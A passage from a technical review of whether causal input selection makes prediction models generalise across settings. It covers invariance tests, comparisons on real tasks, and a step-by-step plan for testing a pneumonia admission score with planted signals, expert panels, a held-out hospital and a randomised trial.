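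In a harder simulation with 1,000 inputs and four causes, Patel first narrowed the inputs down to ten, which left 210 possible sets of four. At most one of these could be the true set, but the test passed an average of 25 with 500 cases and 4 with 2,000. Reporting only the inputs common to all passing sets produced no false causes with 2,000 cases, but it produced an average of 0.38 per run with 1,000 cases because the test sometimes rejected the true set. The theorem by Peters and colleagues assumes a valid test, which nobody can guarantee for complicated relationships.

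More cases do not help if the settings are too alike. In the example from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the effect's weight was σ²/(σ² + 1), where σ² is the variance of the cause. If σ² is 1 in one setting and 4 in another, the weights are clearly different, at 0.50 and 0.80. If σ² is 10 and 11, they are nearly equal, at 0.909 and 0.917. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which researchers made two training settings more and more alike. The non-causal input became "spuriously invariant", and the causal one became harder to identify.

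The asthma rule could pass for the same reason. If every hospital in the data sends all its asthmatic patients to intensive care, their death rate is equally low everywhere, and adding more records or more hospitals with the same practice would show no difference. Comparing these hospitals with one that gave fewer asthmatic patients intensive care would expose the problem. Developers therefore need data from settings that differ in the practice they are worried about.

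A relationship can be the same in every observed setting and change in the next. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, prove that a model can pass a stability test using only some of the causes, then fail when one of the missing causes changes. Suppose 10 percent of heavily indebted borrowers with jobs default, compared with 40 percent of those who have lost their jobs. If a tenth of these borrowers have lost their jobs at each of two bank branches, the default rate is 13 percent at both, and a model that uses debt but not job loss passes the test. In a town where half of them have lost their jobs, the rate is 25 percent, so the model's estimate of 13 percent is too low.

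If the lender did have records from that town, debt would fail the test. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) notes that when some causes are unobserved, the relationship between the observed causes and the outcome can change across settings even though all the causes still act in the same way. The lender would then have to discard debt, which is a cause of default, or find out who had lost their jobs.

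## Whether using only causal inputs improves predictions elsewhere

Removing an input such as collection calls usually lowers accuracy on familiar cases, as happened with the invariant rule learner on most of its real data sets. Developers accept this loss in the hope of a larger gain in places where calls relate differently to the outcome. A theorem supports this hope under strict conditions. However, in a comparison on 16 real prediction tasks, models that used every available input predicted better in the new places too.

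### The worst-case argument

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the theorem before testing whether it helps in practice. Suppose the outcome y depends on its causal parents through fixed weights, plus noise, and all of those parents are among the model's inputs. A new setting may change the inputs in any way and by any amount, but it may not change how the parents produce the outcome. Then

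θ_causal = argmin_θ max_Q E_Q[loss(y, f_θ(x))]

where f_θ is the predictor with weights θ, and Q is any setting that interventions on the inputs could create. In words, no other weights have a lower worst-case error than the causal ones.

For a linear model and squared error, a short proof shows that the causal predictor, which puts the right weight on every causal parent and no weight on anything else, has the lowest worst-case error across settings. It is wrong only by the noise, so its average error is the same in every setting. Any other predictor has a weight that is off by some amount d on at least one input. If a new setting fixes that input at a and the other inputs at 0, the predictor's average squared error is d²a² higher than the causal predictor's. Because a can be arbitrarily large, so can the error.

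A lender whose model relies on collection calls would face such a setting if an agency began calling every borrower every day. But the guarantee covers only the worst case. Where agencies work much as before, a model that uses the calls can still be far more accurate than one that uses only causal inputs.

Using only causal inputs has improved predictions in tests where researchers deliberately broke a non-causal association. *PRISM* (2026) reports a simulation in which the effects of the outcome were no longer related to it at test time. Models that used the outcome's two causal parents reached an area under the ROC curve of about 0.72, while models that used the inputs most correlated with the outcome reached 0.49, no better than guessing. Models that used the outcome's whole Markov blanket also did badly, because the blanket includes the effects. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*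 (2025) reports a test with handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue. When the colours changed, ordinary training had a worst-case error of about 95 percent, compared with 25 percent for a model trained on grey versions of the images.

### Sixteen tasks with real records

Nastl and Hardt tested whether ordinary changes of place or population are severe enough for the theorem to matter. They used 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with one setting for training and a new one for testing. In the diabetes task, for example, the settings are racial groups.

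They sorted the inputs by hand, drawing on published research and a medical practitioner's advice.

| Group | What it includes | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Inputs that almost certainly influence the outcome, where the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | All the causal inputs, plus those that plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome may influence them too | Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol |
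| Effects of the outcome | Inputs that the outcome almost certainly influences, where the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance |

The strict causal list was often very short. For deaths in hospital, it kept 5 of 7,491 inputs, while the wider list kept 1,445.

For each list, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed to work in new settings, about 42,000 models in all. None of these is a small score or rule list that a person could read, so the results apply only indirectly to readable systems.

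In all 16 tasks, the models that used every input had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, both in the setting where they were trained and in the new one. Models using the arguably causal inputs did better than models using the strictly causal ones in every task. In seven tasks, models limited to the causal inputs did little more than predict the more common outcome for everybody.

A model can be less accurate where it was trained but lose less accuracy elsewhere, so the size of the drop also matters. In seven tasks, Nastl and Hardt found a significantly smaller drop with all the inputs than with only the causal ones. The causal inputs gave a smaller drop only for deaths in hospital, again because the model predicted the more common outcome.

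Five tasks had inputs that were clearly effects of the outcome. Used alone, these inputs predicted no better than a constant in the original setting, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new setting. Yet adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also tested five special training methods on the eight tasks with enough training settings. Among these, invariant risk minimisation looks for a summary of the inputs for which the same predictor is best in every training setting, and risk extrapolation penalises differences in error between settings. None of the five improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Algorithms that infer causes from data seldom returned any. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause in one of six tasks, and another algorithm returned the number of weeks a person had worked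 in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

Since some labels were probably wrong, Nastl and Hardt also moved single inputs between lists and tried 500 random sets of inputs per task. Almost none predicted better than the full set. The exceptions all came from a task about whether pupils answer an exercise correctly. There, dropping the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy at new schools, even though that skill is one of the most obvious causes in the study.

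Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory". They conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these, and that supporters of causal methods should find real data sets where the methods succeed. For example, they suggest predicting which pneumonia patients would die outside hospital.

They also give a simple reason why using all the inputs, causal or not, can work. Suppose two bank branches have the same kinds of borrowers in different proportions, and each kind defaults at the same rate at both branches. The best possible predictor at one branch is then also the best at the other, whether or not its inputs are causes.

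### Causes that change and associations that last

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* by re-examining the study's plots of how much each input's relation to the outcome changed between settings. They looked at the three tasks in which the causal models had fallen furthest behind. In the income task, the relation changed a great deal for place of birth and race, although Nastl and Hardt had classed both as causal. In a task on public health insurance, it also changed a great deal for age and difficulties with memory and sight. The relation barely changed for many inputs outside the causal lists, so the full models had reliable signals that the causal models lacked.

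Machlanski and colleagues infer that some labels were wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders, and they criticize the study for not checking stability before choosing the inputs. This criticism is only partly convincing, because a developer about to enter a new setting usually has no records from it to check, and choosing inputs because they were stable there would have decided the result in advance.

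The labels may also have been right, but the causes may have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California. If this is common, the theorem's central condition fails even when the developer knows every cause.

### How much has to change

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which they could turn a non-causal association up, down or around. A version with one input of each kind shows where the balance tips:

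y = x + s·r + noise

Here x is the cause, r is the non-causal input, and s is the strength of the association with r. All three terms on the right are independent, and x, r and the noise each have mean 0 and variance 1. Training takes place at s = 1, so a regression on both inputs learns a weight of 1 for each, and a regression on x alone also gives x a weight of 1. In a new setting, the errors are:

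- for x alone, y − x = s·r + noise, with an average square of 1 + s²
- for both inputs, y − x − r = (s − 1)·r + noise, with an average square of 1 + (1 − s)²

The causal predictor wins when s² is less than (1 − s)², which means when s is below 0.5.

| Strength of the association in the new setting | Error with x alone | Error with both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.56 | 1.06 |
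| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (gone) | 1 | 2 |
| −1 (reversed) | 2 | 5 |

The association has to lose more than half its strength before dropping r improves predictions. The causal predictor's error also varies between settings, contrary to the theorem, because r is a proxy for something that affects y and that x does not capture.

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work out a similar balance for a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. All the noise has variance 1. In the new population, the causes and the first symptom each shift by t, while the second symptom keeps its relation to the disease.

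| Inputs | Squared error in the new population |
|---|---|
| The two causes | 1 |
| The two causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| All four inputs | 1/3 + t²/9 |

A model that uses all the inputs predicts better than one that uses only the causes until t reaches √6, or about 2.45 standard deviations of the noise. It predicts better than a model that uses the causes and the stable symptom until t reaches about 1.22. A strict rule against using effects of the outcome would also exclude the stable symptom, even though adding it halves the causal model's error at no risk.

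Predictions can be even worse when a search finds only some of the causes. If the training settings differ only in the first cause, invariant causal prediction finds that cause and misses the second. A model that uses only the first cause has an error of 2 + t², which grows without limit as t grows, even though its only input is a cause.

A developer who knows some outcomes from the new population can use them to choose between the candidate models. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between two models. With far fewer cases, no method can reliably pick the better one. Large shifts are therefore the easiest to handle, because it takes fewer cases to identify the model that fails.

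### Missing causes and their proxies

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success of using all inputs to hidden confounders. An input that carries information about a confounder can reduce the error when the confounder becomes more or less common, even if the input doesn't influence the outcome.

The lender described earlier never asks about jobs. Among its heavily indebted borrowers, 10 percent of those with jobs default, as do 40 percent of those without. In its home town, a tenth of these borrowers have lost their jobs, so its model predicts that 13 percent will default. The model predicts the same rate in a new town where half have lost their jobs, but 25 percent default there.

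Suppose the application form also asks for a work telephone number. Nine in ten borrowers with jobs give one, and nobody without a job does. At home, 10 percent of those who give a number default, compared with about 26 percent of those who don't. A model using these rates predicts that about 19 percent of borrowers in the new town will default. This is still below the actual 25 percent, but much closer than the earlier prediction of 13 percent.

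Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison of input lists on up to eight of the same tasks. The table shows the average percentage accuracy in new settings.

| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Training for the worst group | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
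| Risk extrapolation | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For four of the five methods, most or all of the gain over the causal list came from the arguably causal inputs. Adding the remaining inputs changed little, and for three methods it slightly lowered the average. The strict lists may therefore have done badly mainly because they left out real causes that nobody could be sure of. A developer who removes only the inputs that clearly cannot be causes might lose very little predictive performance.

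The evidence for hidden confounders is indirect. Reddy and colleagues show that the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them all differed between settings in these data. Hidden confounders would produce such differences, but so would causes whose effects vary between settings.

### Causal knowledge as guidance

Some recent methods use causal knowledge to guide the choice of inputs without excluding any. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) infers a causal diagram from the data and uses it to guide a program that builds new inputs from old ones, for example by multiplying two together. The program favours likely causes but can use any input that improves its predictions. The researchers tested it on American census records and measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.

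| Task and change of setting | Original inputs | Similar program without a diagram | Program with a diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.688 | 0.633 | 0.737 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.666 | 0.392 | 0.765 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.597 | 0.371 | 0.721 |

The two programs differ in more than the diagram, so the table overstates what causal guidance alone contributes. The advantage also depends on the theorem's conditions. In data with known causes, it shrank from 4.3 percent with one true cause missing to 1.2 percent with three missing. The advantage disappeared when the researchers strongly changed how the causes affected the outcome.

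Guidance matters most when a model has room for only a few inputs, as a readable score does. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, choose a fixed number of inputs by minimising

average error + λ × variance of the error across settings

where λ sets how much stability counts. They use invariant causal prediction only to suggest promising candidates. On 12 data sets with artificial shifts, choosing inputs strictly by invariant causal prediction beat methods based on correlation, and the guided method beat both. On records of credit card customers, the F1 scores were 0.748 for the strict method, 0.762 for the guided one and 0.742 for the best of the rest. This does not conflict with Nastl and Hardt's result, because the comparison includes no model with all the inputs.

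The strongest result on real patients comes from *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026), which describes a model with causal constraints, including published ranges for some predictors of heart and lung risk. Researchers trained the model separately at each of 33 hospitals in a lung-screening trial and compared it with eight other models at the remaining hospitals. It did better in all 264 comparisons. When trained at a single hospital, it also ranked patients elsewhere by risk as well as unconstrained models trained on pooled records from 32 hospitals.

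This is a real gain in new settings, but the reason for it is less clear. Published ranges add knowledge from patients outside the hospital, which would help a model trained on few records even if none of its associations were misleading. Causal designs also don't always exclude other inputs. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) bases its main model on direct causes, but adds a version with all the inputs because the other inputs may contain information that the causes lack.

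### What accuracy elsewhere says about a reason

Accuracy in a new setting is good evidence that a reason is relevant to the outcome. If a model that uses work telephone numbers predicts well in several towns, the lender can expect it to predict well in similar towns.

Better predictions in a new place are much weaker evidence that the reason is causal. The telephone number improved predictions in the new town, even though giving a number does not prevent defaults.

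A model can also predict well elsewhere because of the kind of curves it fits. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, found that additive models with pairwise terms lost less accuracy than boosted trees when inputs fell in ranges missing from the training data, probably because the additive models' curves are smooth. They did not test what happens when an association no longer holds. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026), which uses causal diagrams to guide clinical predictions, bases its claim about causal structure on simulated data and on controls with random diagrams, not on the accuracy gained with patients' records.

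A loss of accuracy is just as hard to interpret, because the model based on debt failed in the new town even though debt is a cause of default.

A model can also have high average accuracy despite a bad rule that affects few people. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma, and the hospital treats them all at home, where 10 die. A model that predicts survival for all 50 is wrong about those 10, which lowers its accuracy by one percentage point. Better predictions for the other 950 patients could easily make up for that, and if the hospital chose by accuracy, it would then pick the model with the asthma rule.

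## How to test a protection before it is used

To check whether a constraint keeps non-causal rules, like the one about asthma, out of a model, developers need tests whose results would change noticeably if the model used such a rule.

### What held-out accuracy misses

Held-out accuracy doesn't fall when a non-causal relationship is as strong in the held-out cases as in the training cases. It also barely changes when a bad rule affects few patients, because a rule that changes accuracy by d among a share s of patients changes overall accuracy by s × d.

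The Pittsburgh team had 4,352 test patients, so an accuracy of 90 percent would have a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points. A rule that affects 5 percent of patients would have to change accuracy among them by 18 points to shift the overall figure by two standard errors. Wang and colleagues advise measuring an edit's effect on the patients it touches, because overall measures barely change when someone edits a small part of one curve.

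*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about how a model works should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For example, the claim "the model does not treat asthma as a sign of safety" becomes falsifiable once the hospital states in advance what change in the score would disprove it.

### Seven tests

The last column of the table shows which of the four demands on a defensible decision each test bears on.

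| Test | Question | What to record | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | Does the method find the causes when someone knows them? | Share of runs that use only the causes | Relevance |
| Planted signal | Does training pick up a strong non-causal input? | Share of decisions that change with that input | Relevance, effectiveness |
| Corrupted structure | Does the evaluation notice wrong links? | Share of corrupted versions that score worse | Relevance |
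| Changing one input | Does the input affect the score as stated? | Change in scores and decisions | Truthfulness, lawfulness |
| Later period or other site | Does the relationship recur? | Predicted and actual outcomes in each group | Relevance |
| Expert review | Do people recognise bad rules? | Detections and false alarms | Lawfulness, effectiveness |
| Trial of decisions | Do people fare better when staff use the system? | Outcomes in randomly assigned groups | Effectiveness |

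A developer who simulates data writes the equations and so knows which relationships are causal. Godon and colleagues ran this test with data in which an effect of the outcome predicted it better than its causes did. Even 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent, because a method with that rate would pass all 100 about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test's main weakness is that simulated data usually satisfy the method's assumptions, so developers should repeat it with a hidden confounder, with settings that are more alike, and with no more cases than their real data contain.

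One way to test a protection is to plant a signal in real records. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a model on them. They then added the tag to X-rays that the model had put in other age groups and measured the share that it moved to the pre-puberty group, which they called the spurious score. They classified a model as relying on the tag if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 on every planted signal.

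A developer can also test a protection by planting a signal in a table of loans or patients, but the signal has to be one that the protection could miss. In a rule-fact network, this means planting it in an input that the experts have allowed. The developer should also run the test on an unprotected model. If that model ignores the signal too, the signal was too weak to test the protection. Planted signals can't represent problems that nobody thought of.

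Planting a flaw in a finished model tests the reviewers instead of the training. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each. If f(x) is the clean model's score in log-odds, the flawed copy computes

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

where δ is the flaw. One type of flaw lowered the score by 1 for a group of patients, which turns a risk of 20 percent into about 8 percent. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and another added a sudden step to a curve. Liu and Yang fixed the list of flaws and the rules for judging before the audits began. They also included the eight clean models, so that they could count false alarms.

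A developer can test the evaluation itself by reversing or replacing some of the experts' links, retraining the system and checking whether its score gets worse. The changed links must lie on a path to the outcome. In Straub's simulations, the score hardly got worse, even with half the rules changed. This test cannot detect a mistake that is in the experts' original network and in every altered copy.

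Changing one input while holding the others fixed shows whether the stated reason affects the score. This test can miss an effect that has moved to a proxy, as the asthma effect moved to inhaler use under the monotonicity constraint. Changing asthma alone would then make no difference, but changing asthma and inhaler use together would still lower the predicted risk. The lender has the same problem because district can act as a proxy for group membership, so it should also compare average scores between groups and have a lawyer review any difference. Changing inputs shows how the model behaves but not what would happen to a real patient.

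Records from a later period or another site show whether a relationship recurs. Liu and Yang collected 601 unexpected relationships that a language model found in their eight clean models. Only 11 percent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Even a correct reading of a model is therefore a poor way to learn new facts about patients.

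All 68 relationships that held also kept their direction when Liu and Yang left out one country at a time. This is a fairly weak check, because the trial covered 36 countries and leaving out one usually changes little. Training in some countries and testing in another would be a stricter check, but it would still miss the asthma pattern if treatment were the same in every country.

Only a trial, such as the one the Pittsburgh team proposed, directly measures what happens when people act on the system's output. The hospital should choose at random which doctors or wards use the system. The result applies to the version and use that the hospital tested. Trials are slow and can harm patients, so the other tests should come first.

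### Whether people notice a bad rule

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could detect a planted signal. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge models that identify dog breeds. They told some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

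| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants clearly rejected the flawed models only when they had been warned and saw scores for named concepts. In separate measurements, the highlighting methods often marked the planted signal even when the model did not rely on it, which could cause false alarms.

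This study tested explanations added to opaque image models, so the results don't show how well people would review a readable system. Studies of readable models suggest that people still miss a lot.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model, and five had an opaque model with added explanations. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. In one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed this problem. One user of the additive model said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of suspicion,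 and rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7.

In a later survey of 197 people, some participants saw explanations with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs looked the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. But people read the charts of additive models more accurately and were more sceptical of the rearranged versions.

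In a later experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 practitioners five questions about a similar model and its data. Those with plots of an additive model took about 4 minutes and got 44 percent right, while those with an ordinary model and no special tools took about 20 minutes and got 59 percent right. Those with an interactive dashboard for the additive model got 41 percent right. The questions were about which relationships the model had learned, not whether those relationships were causal, but the result suggests that clear charts can encourage people to stop looking too soon.

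More detail about a model can also distract people from an unusual case. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 participants across four experiments estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Everyone received the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights. The model greatly overestimated the prices of apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and people who saw the weights were less likely to correct these errors. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers pointed out that these apartments were unusual. People who saw the weights also corrected more errors in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model.

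The format of a model also affects how people use it. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman presented one model either as rules or as a score. People relied more on the score and made more costly errors with it. But in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), participants who saw rule-based explanations became more confident, while their average result went from 2.27 to 2.23 out of 4. Reviewers should therefore see a system in the form that its users will see.

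Reading rules one at a time may not be enough. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) describes sets of readable rules in which several apply to the same case and push the prediction in opposite directions. Reviewers of such sets need to see the combined result for whole cases as well as each rule.

Experts can find many suspicious rules when software flags which ones to check. In a case study in *RuleExplorer* (2024), two experts examined the 20 most anomalous rules in a model for credit applications. They found one that probably came from a spurious association, then attributed 15 more to the same cause. However, nobody had planted these rules, so there were no known correct answers to show how many of the objections were false alarms. Reviewers may also disagree. *DISCO* (2024) reports that when people judged whether a text classifier's rules were good reasons, their agreement was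 slightly worse than chance on one model but high on some others.

A language model can do part of the reviewing. Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra audit each of their models three times, using only the models' predictions. It found 23 of the 24 planted flaws every time and missed only the smallest reversal. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models. A program could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60 percent of those failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15 percent of the 1,089 described something the program could not find in the model.

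The instructions named the three kinds of problem, so the high detection rate may not extend to other kinds. A simple script written to find those three kinds caught all 24 problems. A hospital could use a language model to flag possible problems, have a program check each one, and show doctors only those the program confirms.

None of these studies reports both detections and false alarms for people looking for planted non-causal rules in a readable model. A hospital that relies on expert review should therefore measure how well its own reviewers do.

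### A plan for a hospital admission model

Suppose four hospitals want to use an additive score to decide which pneumonia patients can go home. The developers have left out everything recorded after admission and required that known risk factors never lower the score. Before training, the hospitals set the thresholds and ask someone outside the team to choose the planted signals and keep the list secret. The figures for these hospitals are invented, and the thresholds are suggestions.

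The outsider first adds a fictitious lung disease to the records of 5 percent of the patients who died and 10 percent of those who survived. If 10 percent of all patients died, those with the disease have a death rate of 5.3 percent, so the disease looks protective. The outsider also adds a medicine to the records of 80 percent of the patients with the disease and nobody else. The constraint stops the disease from lowering the score, but the model can still learn to lower the score for patients who take the medicine.

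After training, the team adds the disease and the medicine to the records of 1,000 other patients and counts how many decisions change from "admit" to "home". If an unprotected model changes fewer than 10 percent of the decisions, the signal was too weak. The protected model passes if it changes no more than 1 percent. If it fails, the team has to constrain the medicine as well and repeat the test with a new signal.

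Next, ten reviewers examine 60 rules on their own. The panel should include lung specialists, intensive care nurses and someone who knows how staff fill in the records. Forty of the rules are controls with good evidence for their direction and approximate size. The other 20 are planted, five of each kind:

- a risk factor that seems protective because of treatment, such as diabetes lowering the risk;
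- a risk factor with the right direction but too small an effect, such as asthma raising the risk only from 10 to 12.5 percent;
- an effect of the outcome, such as a chaplain's visit raising the risk;
- a feature of the paperwork, such as an old version of the admission form raising the risk.

Reviewers don't know how many rules are planted. Before they see each rule, they write down the direction and size they expect, because people in the apartment study did better when they made their own estimate first. They then accept or object to the rule and state how sure they are. If someone is 90 percent sure on average but right only 60 percent of the time, the team should not treat that person's confidence as evidence.

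The number of objections needed to reject a rule affects both detections and false alarms. Suppose each reviewer independently objects to half of the planted rules and a tenth of the controls.

| Objections needed | Planted rules rejected | Controls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 7% |
| 5 of 10 | 62% | 0.2% |

Three objections would be a reasonable threshold, but real panels will probably find fewer problems than an average detection rate suggests, because people tend to miss the same ones. In the study of 11 data scientists, ten noticed one of the problems and only one noticed another. If every problem had the average chance of being noticed, five such people would together find 93 percent of them. With the actual rate for each problem, they would find only 81 percent.

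The review passes if the panel rejects at least 18 of the 20 planted rules and at most 4 of the 40 controls. A result of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72 percent, and even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a rate as low as 86 percent. The team should also check the results for each kind of planted rule separately. If the panel caught 18 rules but missed two of the five with too small an effect, it would need to recheck every risk factor of that kind.

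Developers should hold out the hospital whose practice differs most from the others. Suppose three of the hospitals send 90 percent of asthmatic patients to intensive care, and the fourth sends 30 percent. With the death rates from the earlier example, 6.5 percent of asthmatic patients die at the first three and 15.5 percent at the fourth. The developers train the model on data from the first three hospitals and test it on 4,000 patients at the fourth, 200 of whom have asthma.

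An unprotected model predicts 13 deaths among the 200, but 31 die. The protected model predicts about 20, which is closer because it no longer counts asthma as a sign of safety. The remaining shortfall of 11 is about 2.6 standard errors, though it involves fewer than 0.3 percent of that hospital's patients. If the team checks ten groups and stops when deaths in any group exceed the prediction by more than 2.5 standard errors, a sound model has about a 6 percent chance of failing by accident. The protected model fails this test, so the hospitals should not use it.

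If the team responds by raising the asthma score, the fourth hospital can no longer provide an independent test, because its results have shaped the model. The team would need to test the revised model on later records or at a fifth hospital. Even a good result on that test would not show what happens to asthmatic patients at home, so doctors should continue to admit them unless separate evidence shows that home treatment is safe.

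If the revised model passes, it runs silently for a few months while doctors decide as usual. A trial then compares wards that use the score with wards that don't. The trial needs about 2,300 low-risk patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in their rate of severe outcomes from 1 to 2 percent, and more if patients within a ward tend to have similar outcomes. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial early.

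Any one of these results should stop deployment:

- the planted disease and medicine change more than 1 percent of decisions;
- the panel rejects fewer than 18 planted rules or more than 4 controls;
- deaths in any group at the held-out hospital exceed the prediction by more than 2.5 standard errors;
- patients in the trial do worse where doctors use the score, by more than a margin set in advance.

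High overall accuracy should not override any of them.

### After an edit, retraining or launch

Changing one part of a model can affect others. When researchers forced an additive model's blood pressure curve to go in one direction and refitted the model, the curves for other inputs also changed slightly, according to *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023). After each edit or retraining, the team should compare every curve with the previous version, confirm that earlier edits are still in place, and run both versions on the same fixed set of patients. A doctor should review every case where the model's decision changes.

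A repair can also break decisions that were right before. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hid a faulty rule in each of several networks that make clinical decisions, then repaired the networks. A repair succeeded if the error among cases that only the hidden rule affected fell to 5 percent or less, and the researchers separately counted the correct decisions that each repair made wrong. None of the 12 repairs covering four kinds of rule made any correct decision wrong. The researchers also tested the repaired networks in the lower-precision number format often used to run networks quickly.

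The hospitals should repeat the planted-signal test after retraining and use new planted rules for each review. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants had to reject explanations that relied on an irrelevant detail, such as rush-hour traffic. A few said it was easier to memorise the correct explanations than to learn to recognise bad ones, so the researchers changed some of the material.

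Once the score is in use, the hospitals should track what happens to the patients they send home, including any who later go to a different hospital. If they send 200 patients home each month and expect 1 percent to die within 30 days, that is two deaths. Six or more would occur by chance in fewer than 2 percent of months, so that many should prompt an immediate review. They should also count deaths separately for groups such as people with asthma, over a longer period if the numbers are small.

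Training on new records requires caution because the score has influenced them. If the score leads doctors to send more patients with heart disease to intensive care, a model trained on them may learn that heart disease indicates low risk, as earlier models did with asthma. The hospitals should therefore record each score, the doctor's decision and the treatment, so that the next team can tell whether patients survived because their risk was low or because they received more care.
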